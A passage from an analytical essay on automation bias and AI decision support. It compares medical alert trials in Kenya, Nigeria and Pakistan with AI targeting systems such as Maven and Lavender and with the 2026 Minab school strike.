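Senior officers decide whether to buy these systems and how subordinates should use them, so their attitudes matter even when they don't operate the systems themselves. In *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023. The officers read about AI systems in a fictional war against a major power. Lushenko randomly varied nine features, including each system's purpose, precision and independence from human control, to estimate how much each feature affected trust.

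On a scale from 0 to 1, average trust was 0.70 for the most precise systems and 0.59 for the least precise. Trust was higher for systems that collect intelligence than for those that carry out strikes. International regulation and some human control also increased trust. Lushenko argues that these preferences contradict claims that soldiers defer uncritically to machines. His earlier article *Trust but verify* (2024) similarly reports that service members question the merits of working with AI.

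But the officers rated imaginary systems and did not have to decide what to do with their output. They also knew how precise each system was supposed to be. A commander in a war may know a system's overall test results but not whether it is right about a particular building on the target list. Trusting a more precise system is sensible, but it could lead people to check that system less carefully.

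Software may also influence a decision by rewriting the information people read. In *Shaping Choices* (2025), 274 American undergraduates read about a possible military operation, either to kill an enemy leader or to clear explosives from a village. Both operations could harm civilians. Some read only a version full of military jargon, and others also received a plain-language version produced by AI. The description then gave the odds as either a 50% chance of success or a 50% chance of failure.

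Participants rated military action as more desirable when they read the AI-simplified text (6.48 on average, against 5.74) and when the scenario was described in terms of success (6.43, against 5.88). Neither the simplified text nor the success framing significantly changed how many chose to act, and the simplified text did not improve comprehension scores. The AI group read both the original and the simplified text, so its higher ratings might have come from spending more time with the scenario rather than from the simpler language.

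The participants were students facing an unfamiliar choice, so the study is weak evidence about officers. But it suggests a risk for software that condenses a target folder into a short brief. A clearer summary might make a strike more appealing without helping the commander understand it better. The experiment compared AI text with jargon, so testing for this risk would require comparing an AI summary with a plain summary written by a human.

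### Why these results don't rule out deference

Fears of blind deference mostly concern conditions that these experiments did not reproduce. The cadets and trainee gunners could look at the aircraft or the person for themselves. Kahn and colleagues left the harder aircraft out of their main analysis because participants could not check the advice about them by eye. Targeting officers often cannot do so either. If software combines phone records, old photographs and informants' reports into one recommendation, the officer may have no separate view of the target to compare it with.

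The cadets also committed to an answer before they saw the advice, and the software then reminded them of their answer. People may be reluctant to abandon a judgement they have just made. In many targeting systems, the software proposes a target first and a person then reviews it. An officer who starts with the software's answer might never form an independent one. The low rate of switching may therefore be partly due to the order in which the cadets answered and saw the advice. That would be useful to designers, but the low rate should not reassure users of systems that show the recommendation first.

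The AI's reliability probably also affects how much people defer to it. Half of the aircraft advice and half of the video labels were wrong. A review by Lyell and Coiera, cited by Kahn and colleagues, found that people make more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varies. People who seldom defer to an unreliable adviser may therefore still defer often to one that is nearly always right.

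Making errors so common lets researchers run experiments with far fewer decisions. If the advice were wrong one time in 50, an experiment would need 10,000 decisions to observe 200 responses to wrong advice. If it is wrong half the time, 400 decisions are enough. But frequent errors also remove the long run of correct advice that might lead an officer to stop checking.

Finally, participants know that researchers are watching. A commenter on Schneier's blog wondered whether being watched had made the Israeli personnel more careful, given press reports that operators of the Lavender system approved some targets in as little as 20 seconds. An experiment cannot easily remove that effect, but recording the time spent on each decision would show whether participants reviewed targets about that quickly.

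### Stress, fatigue and repetition

Some of the Australian trainees complained that the clips were too long and felt no urgency. With 20 seconds and one person to watch, they had time to rely on their own eyes. An officer who is watching several screens and has troops under fire may not have that time. Stress could make people defer to the software more, because accepting a label takes less effort than checking it. But it could also make them ignore the software altogether, much as the Vincennes crew overlooked their own consoles. The experiments give no good basis for predicting which reaction would be more common.

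Neither experiment tested the effects of fatigue. The West Point survey took a median of 12 minutes, and the Australian session lasted about 20 minutes including the questionnaire. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues note that their trainees had no time to become tired, whereas battlefield situations can last for hours. A tired officer might still notice an obvious contradiction, such as a visible truck labeled as a tank, but might not open a second file to check when an image was taken.

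Trust could change with repeated use in ways that researchers cannot observe over a dozen decisions. The trainees often became sceptical after seeing for themselves that a label was wrong, but a targeting officer who approves a strike on the wrong warehouse may never find out. If the software is right 49 times in 50 and nobody tells the officer about the one mistake, the software will seem to the officer to be always right. Soldiers who start out averse to AI could gradually become complacent, so a study of their first encounter with it may be a poor predictor of their behaviour six months later.

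Demand for targets may also grow during a war. A former senior official who had helped deploy AI in combat told Defense One (2026) that forces run out of prepared targets after about two weeks, and commanders then start asking, "how fast can you generate targets?" An officer under that pressure has less reason to look for a flaw in a proposed target than a cadet who loses nothing by disagreeing with an adviser. Defense One found little evidence that the Pentagon was monitoring how AI tools affect their users.

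Orders can matter more than individual bias. Kahn and colleagues warn that procedures could instruct personnel to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, much as the Army trained its Patriot crews to trust their system. A cadet who resists bad advice in a survey might follow the same advice in a unit whose commander expects quick approval.

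## Trials of prompts in medicine and of designs that make people think first

Participants in the military experiments knew that nobody would die because of their answers. Clinics have tested prompts on decisions about real patients, and staff can phone the patients afterwards to ask whether they got better. The clinical trials are therefore the best evidence so far on whether a warning reduces error when the person who receives it still makes the decision.

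### A warning system in Nairobi clinics

Penda Health runs a chain of clinics in and around Nairobi. Clinical officers, who have three years of training and a one-year internship, see most patients. Penda's AI Consult tool reads their notes during the visit and looks for mistakes, but the clinical officer makes every decision. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness et al., 2025) describes a version that ran on GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model now well behind the best.

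The software checks the notes whenever the clinician moves on from an important field, such as the diagnosis or the list of medicines. A green tick means it found no concern. A yellow bell signals a moderate concern, which the clinician can open or ignore. A red alert opens a window that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing, but they can still leave the plan unchanged.

Penda's staff needed many attempts to decide when the tool should interrupt. They first considered checking the notes when a patient left for the pharmacy or laboratory, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan to the patient, and going back on it was awkward. A commander may be similarly reluctant to act on a warning that arrives after staff have briefed the strike. Red alerts about gaps in a patient's history appeared too often, so Penda relaxed the threshold for those but kept red alerts for missing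 vital signs. Without the green tick, clinicians sat waiting in case a warning was coming.

Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at 15 clinics. The study covers 57 clinicians with the tool and 49 without it, from January to April 2025. It reports 39,849 visits, although its two groups add up to 39,579. A panel of 108 physicians, who did not know which clinicians had used the tool, rated the notes from 5,666 randomly chosen visits. In the main seven-week period, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. The paper's figures imply that treatment errors occurred in about 49% of visits with the tool and about 57% without it.

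In the first month, however, the tool made little difference to treatment. Penda ran the software silently for the clinicians without access to count the red alerts they would have received, and both groups finished a similar share of visits with a red alert unresolved. Penda then coached the clinicians who had the tool and told them how they ranked against their colleagues at resolving alerts. Their share of unresolved visits fell to 20%, while the other group's stayed at 40%. Much of the benefit may therefore have come from the coaching and rankings. An army could copy this for warnings that only urge caution, but if software recommends strikes, ranking officers by how often they follow its recommendations would be dangerous.

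Physicians found treatment errors in 34% of the visits where the tool's final verdict on treatment was green, compared with 68% where it was red. A clinician who assumed that green meant the treatment was correct would have missed many mistakes. In the targeting model, this type of error, an error of omission, reduced the benefit of warnings.

The improvement may be smaller than reported. The physicians judged written notes, and the tool encouraged clinicians to write longer ones, so some of the gain may reflect better records rather than better care. When two physicians rated the same visit, they agreed only moderately more often than they would have by chance. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis. Among patients who answered a follow-up call, 3.8% of those treated with the tool did not feel better, compared with 4.3% of the others, a difference that could easily be due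 to chance.

### Better notes, but no clear benefit to patients

A second randomised trial, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, June 2026), measured patients' health more thoroughly. It counted treatment failures within 14 days, such as returning with the same symptoms, needing emergency care or dying. Researchers phoned patients on days 3 and 14, and physicians judged each possible failure without knowing which group the patient was in.

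| | Korom and colleagues | Agweyu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Visits or patients analysed | 39,579 | 9,347 |
| Extra pressure to act on alerts | Coaching and rankings | None added |
| Quality of treatment plans, from notes | 13% fewer errors | Odds of an appropriate plan 1.7 times as high |
| Patients' health, with and without the tool | 3.8% and 4.3% not feeling better | 2.2% and 2.0% treatment failure |
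| Median visit, with and without the tool | 16.4 and 13.0 minutes | 11 and 11 minutes |

The treatment failure rate was slightly higher with the tool, but after statistical adjustment the odds of failure were 23% lower. The results probably differ because clinicians with and without the tool were spread unevenly across clinics. At one clinic, 329 of 353 patients saw a clinician with the tool, while at another only 90 of 675 did. Neither result is statistically significant, and the plausible range after adjustment runs from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more. Agweyu and colleagues had planned the trial to detect a halving of failures, so it could easily have missed a modest benefit.

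Njeri, a clinical officer, told Michigan Public (2026) about a prompt that helped her find a possible heart defect in an infant. She heard a whooshing sound through her stethoscope, and a specialist confirmed the diagnosis. "That child would have just gone home," she said. The prompt could help without containing the diagnosis, because it only had to get her to collect evidence that nobody had yet collected. A targeting prompt might similarly get an officer to request a new photograph.

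But clinicians often responded badly to good warnings. Physicians reviewed 1,000 red alerts from the trial and rated 92% of them definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed 20% of the alerts fully and 57% partly, and ignored the other 232. The reviewers judged 716 of the responses unjustified, so at least 484 of those came from clinicians who had followed the advice to some extent. They may have fixed an easy part of the problem and left a harder one. An army that recorded only whether officers responded to a warning would not know whether they had responded adequately.

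Warnings can also fail because they are hard to see. During the first month of the earlier study, an infant with low oxygen died after the software produced several red alerts, including advice to give oxygen. The alerts were not reliably visible at the time, and Korom and colleagues could not establish whether the clinician had seen them.

For *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (2026), Agweyu, Mwanik and colleagues reviewed 1,469 records from Penda's use of AI in 2024. The software gave actively harmful advice in 115 cases, about 8%, and 67 of those recommendations ended up in the final notes. But in 118 cases, the software helped clinicians fully remove a risk from their own first draft. Penda's internal audit of 100 cases from that year had found no harmful advice. That would almost never happen by chance if the true rate was close to 8%, so the two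 sets of reviewers probably defined harm differently. An army that has its own staff evaluate its warning software could have the same problem.

### What a reader of the file cannot see

*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026), a study in Kano, Nigeria, compared reviewers who read the notes with physicians who had met the patients. Twenty-one health workers examined patients, wrote a plan for each, and revised it after feedback from a language model. A physician at the clinic examined each patient separately, provided the actual treatment, and rated both versions of the plan without being told which was which.

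The health workers changed their prescriptions for 54% of the 660 patients after the AI's feedback, and reported in 95% of visits that it had helped them provide better care. But the physicians found at least one error in 64% of the original plans, and this share was only about one percentage point lower after the feedback, a difference that could be due to chance. Missing medicines became slightly less common, but tests that the physicians considered useless became more common.

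Academic doctors then reviewed the records of 59 patients. By their ratings, the AI reduced the share of plans with errors by 16 percentage points. The physicians who had treated those patients found a reduction of only 4 points, which could again have been due to chance. The academic doctors had more training and may have been right about some long-term risks, such as high blood pressure, but they could judge the plans only against the written records.

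This is a serious problem for tests of targeting software in which experts reread target folders. If the folder for the warehouse omits the clinic, the experts will give a high score to a strike that follows the folder perfectly. The software is also limited by what the folder contains. When Abaluck and colleagues gave the AI the physician's observations instead of the health worker's, its advice about laboratory tests improved, but much of its other advice still conflicted with the physician's plan.

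The health workers were also poor at separating good advice from bad. A later analysis classified each recommendation by whether it would bring the plan closer to the physician's. The counts imply that health workers followed 37% of the recommendations that would have brought the plan closer and 34% of those that would have moved it further away. The physician's plan is an imperfect standard, and another AI classified the recommendations. Even so, the health workers looked independent because they rejected two-thirds of the advice, but they were choosing almost at random.

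### Doctors who receive wrong advice

Researchers can deliberately give physicians dangerous advice about written cases, but no clinic could ethically plant such advice in its own software. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial in Pakistan with 44 physicians, who had all completed 20 hours of training that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. For half the physicians, the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six recommendations.

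Physicians with error-free advice averaged 84.9%, and those with flawed advice averaged 73.3%. After adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. If the errors did not affect scores on the three cases where the advice was sound, they lowered scores on the other three by about 28 points. The training evidently did not protect these physicians, which is a reason for caution about the suggestion that West Point's teaching about AI protected its cadets. Every physician in the trial had some AI advice, so the trial cannot show whether the flawed advice was worse than none.

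*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, describes another simulated study that does make that comparison. Correct AI support made the 223 healthcare professionals much more accurate than they were without it, while incorrect support made them less accurate. The review adds that people defer more when advice is harder to check.

*Augmentation or erosion?* summarises an older experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestions were wrong, accuracy fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among the most experienced. The cadet and gunner experiments did not start with a run of correct suggestions to build trust.

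### Reminders, ignored alerts and nudges

Most prompts in medicine are much simpler than AI Consult. A typical one reminds a doctor that a test is due or warns that a drug is risky for a patient's kidneys. *Computerised clinical decision support systems and absolute improvements in care* (Kwan, Lo and colleagues, 2020) pooled 122 trials of such systems. On average, the systems increased the share of patients who received the recommended care by 5.8 percentage points, but the effect varied widely between trials.

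*Computerized clinical decision support systems for chronic disease management*, a 2011 review, found significant improvements in care in 52% of the trials that measured it, but significant benefits to patients in only 31% of those that measured patients' health. These figures do not show how large the improvements were. *Computerized clinical decision support systems for acute care management* found that alerts and reminders improved what staff did in 9 of 11 trials in emergency and other acute care, a higher success rate than most other types of software had.

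Numerous studies have found that doctors often override, or dismiss, these alerts (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020, *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*). Whether the doctors are right to do so depends heavily on the alert.

*Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients* covers 4,120 warnings about drugs and kidney function. Doctors overrode 78% of them. Reviewers checked 289 of the overrides and judged only 29% appropriate. The 40 doctors who had each received more than 20 warnings overrode 90.5% of them, compared with an average of 70% among the other doctors. This pattern fits alert fatigue, although those 40 doctors may also have treated different patients.

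*Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses*, by contrast, describes a case where it was sensible for doctors to ignore most alerts. Its reviewers examined 382 alerts about 20 drugs whose warnings doctors often overrode, and found that only 7.3% were clinically relevant. The researchers had chosen warnings they expected to be less relevant, so the figure does not describe hospital alerts in general. An army that found its officers dismissing nine warnings in ten would therefore need to check a sample of the dismissed warnings before blaming either the officers or the software.

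Some prompts aim to start a useful action rather than prevent a mistake. Researchers call such a prompt a nudge if it steers people but leaves every option open. *Effect of Integrating Machine Learning Mortality Estimates With Behavioral Nudges to Clinicians* (Manz, Parikh and colleagues, 2020) describes a trial in which software estimated which cancer patients were at high risk of death, and nudges encouraged their clinicians to talk with them about their goals. A later report, *Long-term Effect of Machine Learning–Triggered Behavioral Nudges on Serious Illness Conversations*, covers 20,506 patients. For high-risk patients, the share of visits with such a conversation rose from 3.4% to 13.5%. The share of patients who received cancer drugs at the end of life fell from 10.4% to 7.5%.

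That is a fourfold increase, but 86% of the visits still had no such conversation. A similar nudge might lead more staff to have intelligence agencies vet a target, since they already accept vetting as good practice and reminding them is easier than persuading them that they are wrong. The size of the gain also depends on what the nudge is compared with. In *Clinician- and Patient-Directed Communication Strategies for Patients With Cancer*, a trial of 4,450 patients, nudging both clinicians and patients brought only a marginal improvement over a control group that also received some intervention.

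Researchers disagree about how well nudges work in general. *The effectiveness of nudging* (Mertens, Herberz and colleagues, 2022) pooled more than 200 studies and estimated an average effect of 0.43 standard deviations, which is fairly large for such inexpensive measures. It also found signs of publication bias, which occurs when successful experiments are published more often than failed ones. *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias* (Maier, Bartoš and colleagues, 2022) adjusted the same data for this bias, and the estimate fell to 0.04, with a plausible range that reached zero.

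Such adjustments depend on assumptions about the missing studies. DellaVigna and Linos (2022) avoided this problem in *RCTs to Scale* by obtaining the full records of two large American nudge units, including the failures. Those trials changed behaviour by 1.4 percentage points on average, compared with 8.7 points in trials from academic journals. This suggests that many nudges have small effects, which published results exaggerate. But an average that includes tax letters and cafeteria layouts poorly predicts the effect of a targeting warning about a clinic. An army would have to test its own prompts and publish the failures too.

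### Making people think before they accept advice

If people are bad at telling right advice from wrong, a different design might help. The simplest makes them commit to an answer before they see the advice, as the cadets did. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) tested this on 19 veterinary radiologists. Those who had to record a provisional answer first agreed with the AI less often, whether or not it was right. They were also less likely to ask a colleague for a second opinion when they disagreed with the AI, and they found its advice less useful.

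Committing to an answer first therefore seems to make people more attached to it without making them better judges of the advice. That could reduce wrongful strikes if the software proposes bad targets. But it could increase them if the officer has already decided that the warehouse holds weapons and the software warns about the clinic. The health workers in Kano also wrote their own plan first, and they were still not good at separating good advice from bad.

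A forced pause is another option. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) had 199 people choose healthier ingredients for meals with an AI's help. Some had to decide before seeing the advice, some had to wait for it, and some saw it only if they asked. Together, these designs led people to accept wrong advice less often than when they were simply shown the advice and an explanation, but people still accepted some of it. The designs worked better for people who enjoy effortful thinking. Participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that most reduced overreliance.

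The health workers in Kano, by contrast, gave excellent ratings to feedback that barely improved their plans. Satisfaction is therefore a bad way to choose a prompt, but it still matters because officers may find ways around a design they hate. Prompts also take time, and a half-minute wait that is trivial for a planned strike would use up half the time the Patriot crew had.

An AI can also ask questions instead of giving answers. In *Don't Just Tell Me, Ask Me*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2023) had 204 people judge whether short arguments were logically sound. People spotted flawed arguments better when the AI turned its explanation into a question than when it told them whether the argument was sound and why. However, the arguments contained everything people needed to spot the flaws. A question such as "What recent evidence shows military use?" helps only if an officer can find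 the answer, or will treat the lack of one as a reason to stop.

An AI can also argue the opposite case. Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2024) tested this with groups in *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate*. When a language model argued against another AI's recommendation, the groups showed signs of relying on that recommendation more appropriately, without much extra work. This resembles the inspector general's proposal after the Kabul strike to give someone the job of challenging the team's conclusions. People may start to ignore the AI if it objects to every target. The AI may also invent a plausible objection and cause a needless delay.

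Explanations have had mixed results in helping people check advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that they do not consistently reduce automation bias and can increase trust in wrong recommendations. A link to a dated photograph of a building would at least give an officer something to verify.

The most encouraging recent design gives physicians a second opinion on the AI's advice. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians with AI training diagnosed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The advice contained deliberate errors in three of the cases. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each recommendation, a traffic light and a score averaged from the ratings of three other language models. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the physicians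 who saw only the recommendations. This gain is about half the size of the loss in the Pakistan trial, but the comparison is rough because the two trials used different AI models and physicians.

But the errors in this trial were unusually easy for other models to catch, because researchers had inserted them. Other models may well share the mistakes a language model makes on its own, as the correlation between Sonnet's and Gemini's errors suggests. The trial also tested the benchmark figure and the traffic light together, so it cannot show which helped. A useful follow-up would keep the AI's natural mistakes and test the traffic light alone.

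All these designs are meant to solve a general problem with human–AI teams. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments and found that people with AI did better on average than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The losses were mainly in decision-making tasks. Where people alone were better than the AI alone, adding the AI tended to help, perhaps because those people could also tell when to ignore it.

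Medical research has continued to find this gap. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, a 2026 study of an AI that made suggestions while doctors were still questioning a patient, found a sign of overreliance. It also cites a trial in which access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, even though the model did well alone. Better models will not automatically close the gap, because the team's result also depends on which advice people accept. Better models could make the team more accurate, but an officer who overruled the software would then be wrong more often, which strengthens the argument for letting the software decide.

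### What carries over to targeting

The practical lessons about interruption probably carry over best to targeting, because they don't depend on anything specific to medicine. Penda's staff found that a warning has to arrive before a person announces a decision, that too many red alerts make people stop reading them, and that clinicians ignore even good alerts unless somebody follows up. A targeting cell that prepares strikes over several days could use the same three levels of warning.

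Time is a bigger obstacle in urgent strikes. AI Consult returned its result in under three seconds on average, but visits with the tool in the earlier study lasted more than three minutes longer. Clinicians could also gather new evidence easily. Njeri had a stethoscope, and the additional urine tests in Kano cost about 50 cents each. A drone crew may be able to circle a building for another look but cannot go inside and ask who works there.

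Feedback is much weaker in war than in medicine. The randomised trial in Nairobi lost track of only about 1% of its patients, but after a wrongful strike, the people who know best what happened may be dead or unable to report it. Even medical feedback can mislead. In the earlier Nairobi study, patients given inappropriate medicine were less likely to seek care elsewhere than those given only appropriate medicine (7.9% against 12.3%), apparently because they had got what they wanted. A commander could similarly count a wrongful strike as a success because it destroyed the building.

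People can also learn the wrong lesson from a bad result. Parakh and Feigh (2026), in *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback*, had 26 people play a naval game in which they divided five aircraft between attack and defence. One AI gave advice on attack and another on defence. Players changed their strategy more after a poor result than after a good one, but they often failed to identify the decision that had caused the problem and blamed the wrong adviser. The players saw the score throughout games that lasted at most seven minutes, whereas a targeting team may wait months for an investigation into a decision that involved a dozen people and several pieces of software.

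AI Consult was used in Nairobi clinics, where nobody was trying to trick it. Patients may forget or conceal a symptom, but few have a reason to make one illness look like another. In war, fighters may deliberately deceive, for example by painting a red cross on an arms depot, and they can change their methods. A prompt that worked in last year's trial might therefore fail next month, even with the same software and officers.

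How common errors are may matter even more. Physicians found treatment errors in more than half of the visits without AI Consult, so a warning had a good chance of being justified. At that error rate, about nine in ten warnings from the software in the targeting example would be right, compared with one in seven in the original example. Clinicians would then have a reason to keep reading them.

Rare errors also make a prompt harder to test. Suppose 1% of proposed targets end in a wrongful strike, as in the model without prompts, and a prompt halves that rate. By a standard calculation, a trial would need about 4,700 proposed targets with the prompt and the same number without it to have a good chance of detecting the difference. Investigators would also have to find out which of the buildings had been clinics.

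## AI targeting systems observed in war

No armed force has published a trial like that. Public information about AI targeting systems in war comes from journalists, monitoring groups and a few official statements, and many sources spoke anonymously. According to several sources, planning software had correctly warned before one wrongful strike that intelligence was out of date. The US military changed its software afterwards, and those changes are the closest real example so far of prompts that flag doubts about a target.

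### What Maven and Lavender show their users

Maven began in 2017 as a Pentagon project to develop software that finds objects in drone video. Palantir built the Maven Smart System, which now combines satellite images, drone video, radar data and signals intelligence in one interface. Air Force Times reports that it also classifies targets, recommends weapons and generates strike packages. On its map, yellow outlines mark potential targets, and blue outlines mark friendly forces and no-strike sites such as schools and hospitals. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that staff can plan a strike by clicking and dragging, and that the software can suggest targets and help rank them. Claude, a language model from Anthropic, scans and summarises documents for the system. The New York Times (2026) adds that Claude helps to identify points of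 interest but does not directly create targets.

One screen can contain several kinds of prompt. A blue outline is a caution, a yellow outline is a label that already contains a judgement, and a suggested target is a recommendation. The blue outlines could also lead to errors of omission, because a clinic missing from the data has no outline.

Figures published in 2024 put Maven's accuracy at about 60%, compared with 84% for human analysts, according to Air Force Times. Those figures are now old, and Maven's speed has changed how forces use it more than its accuracy has. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the American think tank CSIS, credits Maven with helping the United States strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war against Iran, which it describes as ten times what was possible before. After three weeks the campaign settled at 300 to 500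 targets a day, according to CSIS figures that Al-Monitor (2026) cites. If a force uses the added capacity to attack ten times as many targets, its error rate has to fall by 90% to keep the number of wrongful strikes the same.

Lavender, an Israeli system, identifies people rather than places. The best-known description of it is *'Lavender'*, which the journalist Yuval Abraham published in +972 Magazine in April 2024 after interviewing six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war in Gaza. By their account, the software scored residents of Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad, using clues such as frequent changes of phone or address. In the first weeks of the war, it marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected fighters.

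### Approvals in about 20 seconds

One of Abraham's sources described spending about 20 seconds on each name before approving it, mainly to confirm that the person was a man, since the armed groups have no women. Abraham also reports that staff had checked a sample of several hundred names by hand and found about 90% correct. The army then let officers adopt the list without examining the intelligence behind each name.

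If that error rate held for all 37,000 people, the software wrongly marked about 3,700 of them. The sources said that it could wrongly mark police officers, civil defence workers, fighters' relatives, people who shared a fighter's name and people using a phone that had once belonged to a fighter. Many of those people would be men, so checking that the person was a man would have caught few of the mistakes. The officer had no information about the other kinds of error.

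The Israeli military disputes this account. It told the *Guardian* that Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of people whom forces may attack. It denied using AI to identify terrorists or to predict whether somebody is one, and said that its rules require analysts to examine every target independently. Those rules could exist even if Abraham's account is true, because officers may neglect them when they are in a hurry. But the two accounts conflict on whether the software predicts who is a fighter, and the military has not published records that would show which is right.

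The 20-second figure is one officer's estimate for one stage of the process. Other staff still had to find the person and plan the attack, so the figure does not measure the time people spent on a whole strike. Pressure to produce more targets may explain the contrast with *Black Box Warfare*, in which serving Israeli personnel were less willing to approve a strike when the information came from software. Nobody in that experiment was under such pressure. Abraham's source described it in Gaza, and said that on days without enough targets, staff attacked people with lower scores.

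Two of the sources said that early in the war the army accepted 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior fighter. Better identification would not have prevented such deaths, because they would be foreseen harm rather than the result of a wrongful strike. The military says it assesses expected harm separately for each target.

### The strike on the school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, at least two missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh primary school in the southern town of Minab. Airwars (2026), a British organisation that records civilian harm, has named at least 157 people who died, including 123 children aged 13 or younger. At least 95 others were wounded. Minab's prosecutor put the death toll at 156, including 120 students, and Iranian state media earlier reported higher numbers. The school had announced it was closing because of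 the war, but parents had at most about 30 minutes to collect their children.

The school stood on land that had belonged to a compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, part of Iran's armed forces. Satellite images from 2013 show a single compound. *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (The New Arab, 2026) says that images from 2016 show a fence between the school and the base, and a separate entrance for the school. By 2018 there were brightly painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarises the Bloomberg investigation that these details come from. The school also had its own website, and Albergotti notes that it appeared in a search of Iranian business listings. American databases still described the site as military.

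Bloomberg reported that at least one American analyst spotted the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system with no connection to the main intelligence database. One reason nobody else corrected the entry, according to the New York Times, is that Iran's navy, which used the neighbouring base, had not been a top priority for the Defense Intelligence Agency. The agency concentrated on Iranian missiles and on China and North Korea. As with the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, somebody in the government had the right information, but the people approving the target did not receive it.

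Minab was probably a deliberate target from a list that analysts had compiled over decades. According to Albergotti's sources, reviewers would normally look at such a target again 24 to 48 hours before the strike. If they noticed an anomaly, they would request a computer comparison of old and new satellite images, which can pick up changes too small for most people to see. It is unclear whether anyone requested one for Minab. Like optional vetting, the procedure has the weakness that somebody must become suspicious first.

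Three sources told CNN that the Pentagon's target-development platform had also repeatedly alerted staff to re-verify old intelligence. Cohen reports in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that senior commanders bypassed these alerts for "expediency" in the rush to provide targets, and that sources said this contributed directly to the strike. If they are right, the alerts were accurate and arrived before the decision, but did not change it.

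A possible reason is that the warning was too general. Public accounts do not establish how many targets in Iran carried it. If most of the files were old, the warning would have appeared on hundreds of valid targets and given commanders little help in finding the one that was now a school. A specific message, such as "Images since 2018 show playground markings", would have been much harder to dismiss than a reminder that the file was old. But the software could have displayed such a message only if somebody had looked at the newer images or the software had analysed them itself.

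Few people were available to check the targets. Bloomberg reported that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had ordered cuts that reduced the Pentagon's civilian-protection staff by roughly 90%, to fewer than 20 people. The team at Central Command, which ran the American campaign, went from ten people to one, and no civilian-harm official reviewed the Minab site. With 1,000 targets to check, one person working 24 hours straight would have had 86 seconds for each. Ten people would have had more than 14 minutes per target, enough for an internet search and a look at a recent image. A real team would concentrate on the riskiest targets and start before the first day, but according to Erfan's summary, the order for an extensive assault came only in the last days of February.

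According to O'Connor's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026), the Pentagon had not published its findings by 26 November. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, has said only that the incident "correlated" with an American attack. Cohen reports that an independent investigator submitted findings in April to Central Command, which let only a handful of officers see what the interviews had revealed. Staff still choosing targets in Iran therefore had little chance to learn from the interviews.

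By early July, the military had also not ordered the usual in-depth intelligence review. An American official told CNN that the investigation had replaced it, while another source said both could have gone ahead at the same time.

### The disagreement over AI's part

Albergotti's sources, who include former military officials, blame the people who compiled the target list. They argue that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, because it can compare images and search public information on a scale human analysts cannot match. Officials involved in the Pentagon's review told Bloomberg that overreliance on AI was one of several causes, along with outdated intelligence and the staff cuts. They said Maven had shortened the work on target lists from hours to minutes. Some staff at Central Command reportedly expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence about the site, but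 it did not.

Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. If both accounts are accurate, the staff relied on Maven to find bad data while Palantir considered that to be the staff's job. That would be an error of omission. It would also explain how the same strike could involve ignored alerts from one piece of software, which warned that intelligence was old, and a missing alert from another, which did not identify the problem at this site.

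These accounts conflict less than their headlines suggest. Human analysts left the wrong entry in the database years before the war. Bloomberg reported that Maven recommended the site, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Both claims may be true, because a system that draws on a database can base its recommendation on a human mistake in the data. Erfan's title goes further than the findings, in which AI is one of three failures.

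Without Maven, the staff would have worked more slowly and prepared fewer targets, and they might have looked at each one longer. They might still have approved the school, since planners without any modern AI bombed the embassy in Belgrade after several reviews. Bloomberg's sources were closer to the investigation than Albergotti's and spoke six months later, which gives their account more weight. But officials whose own work is under review may prefer to blame software, and outsiders cannot check their claims against the full report.

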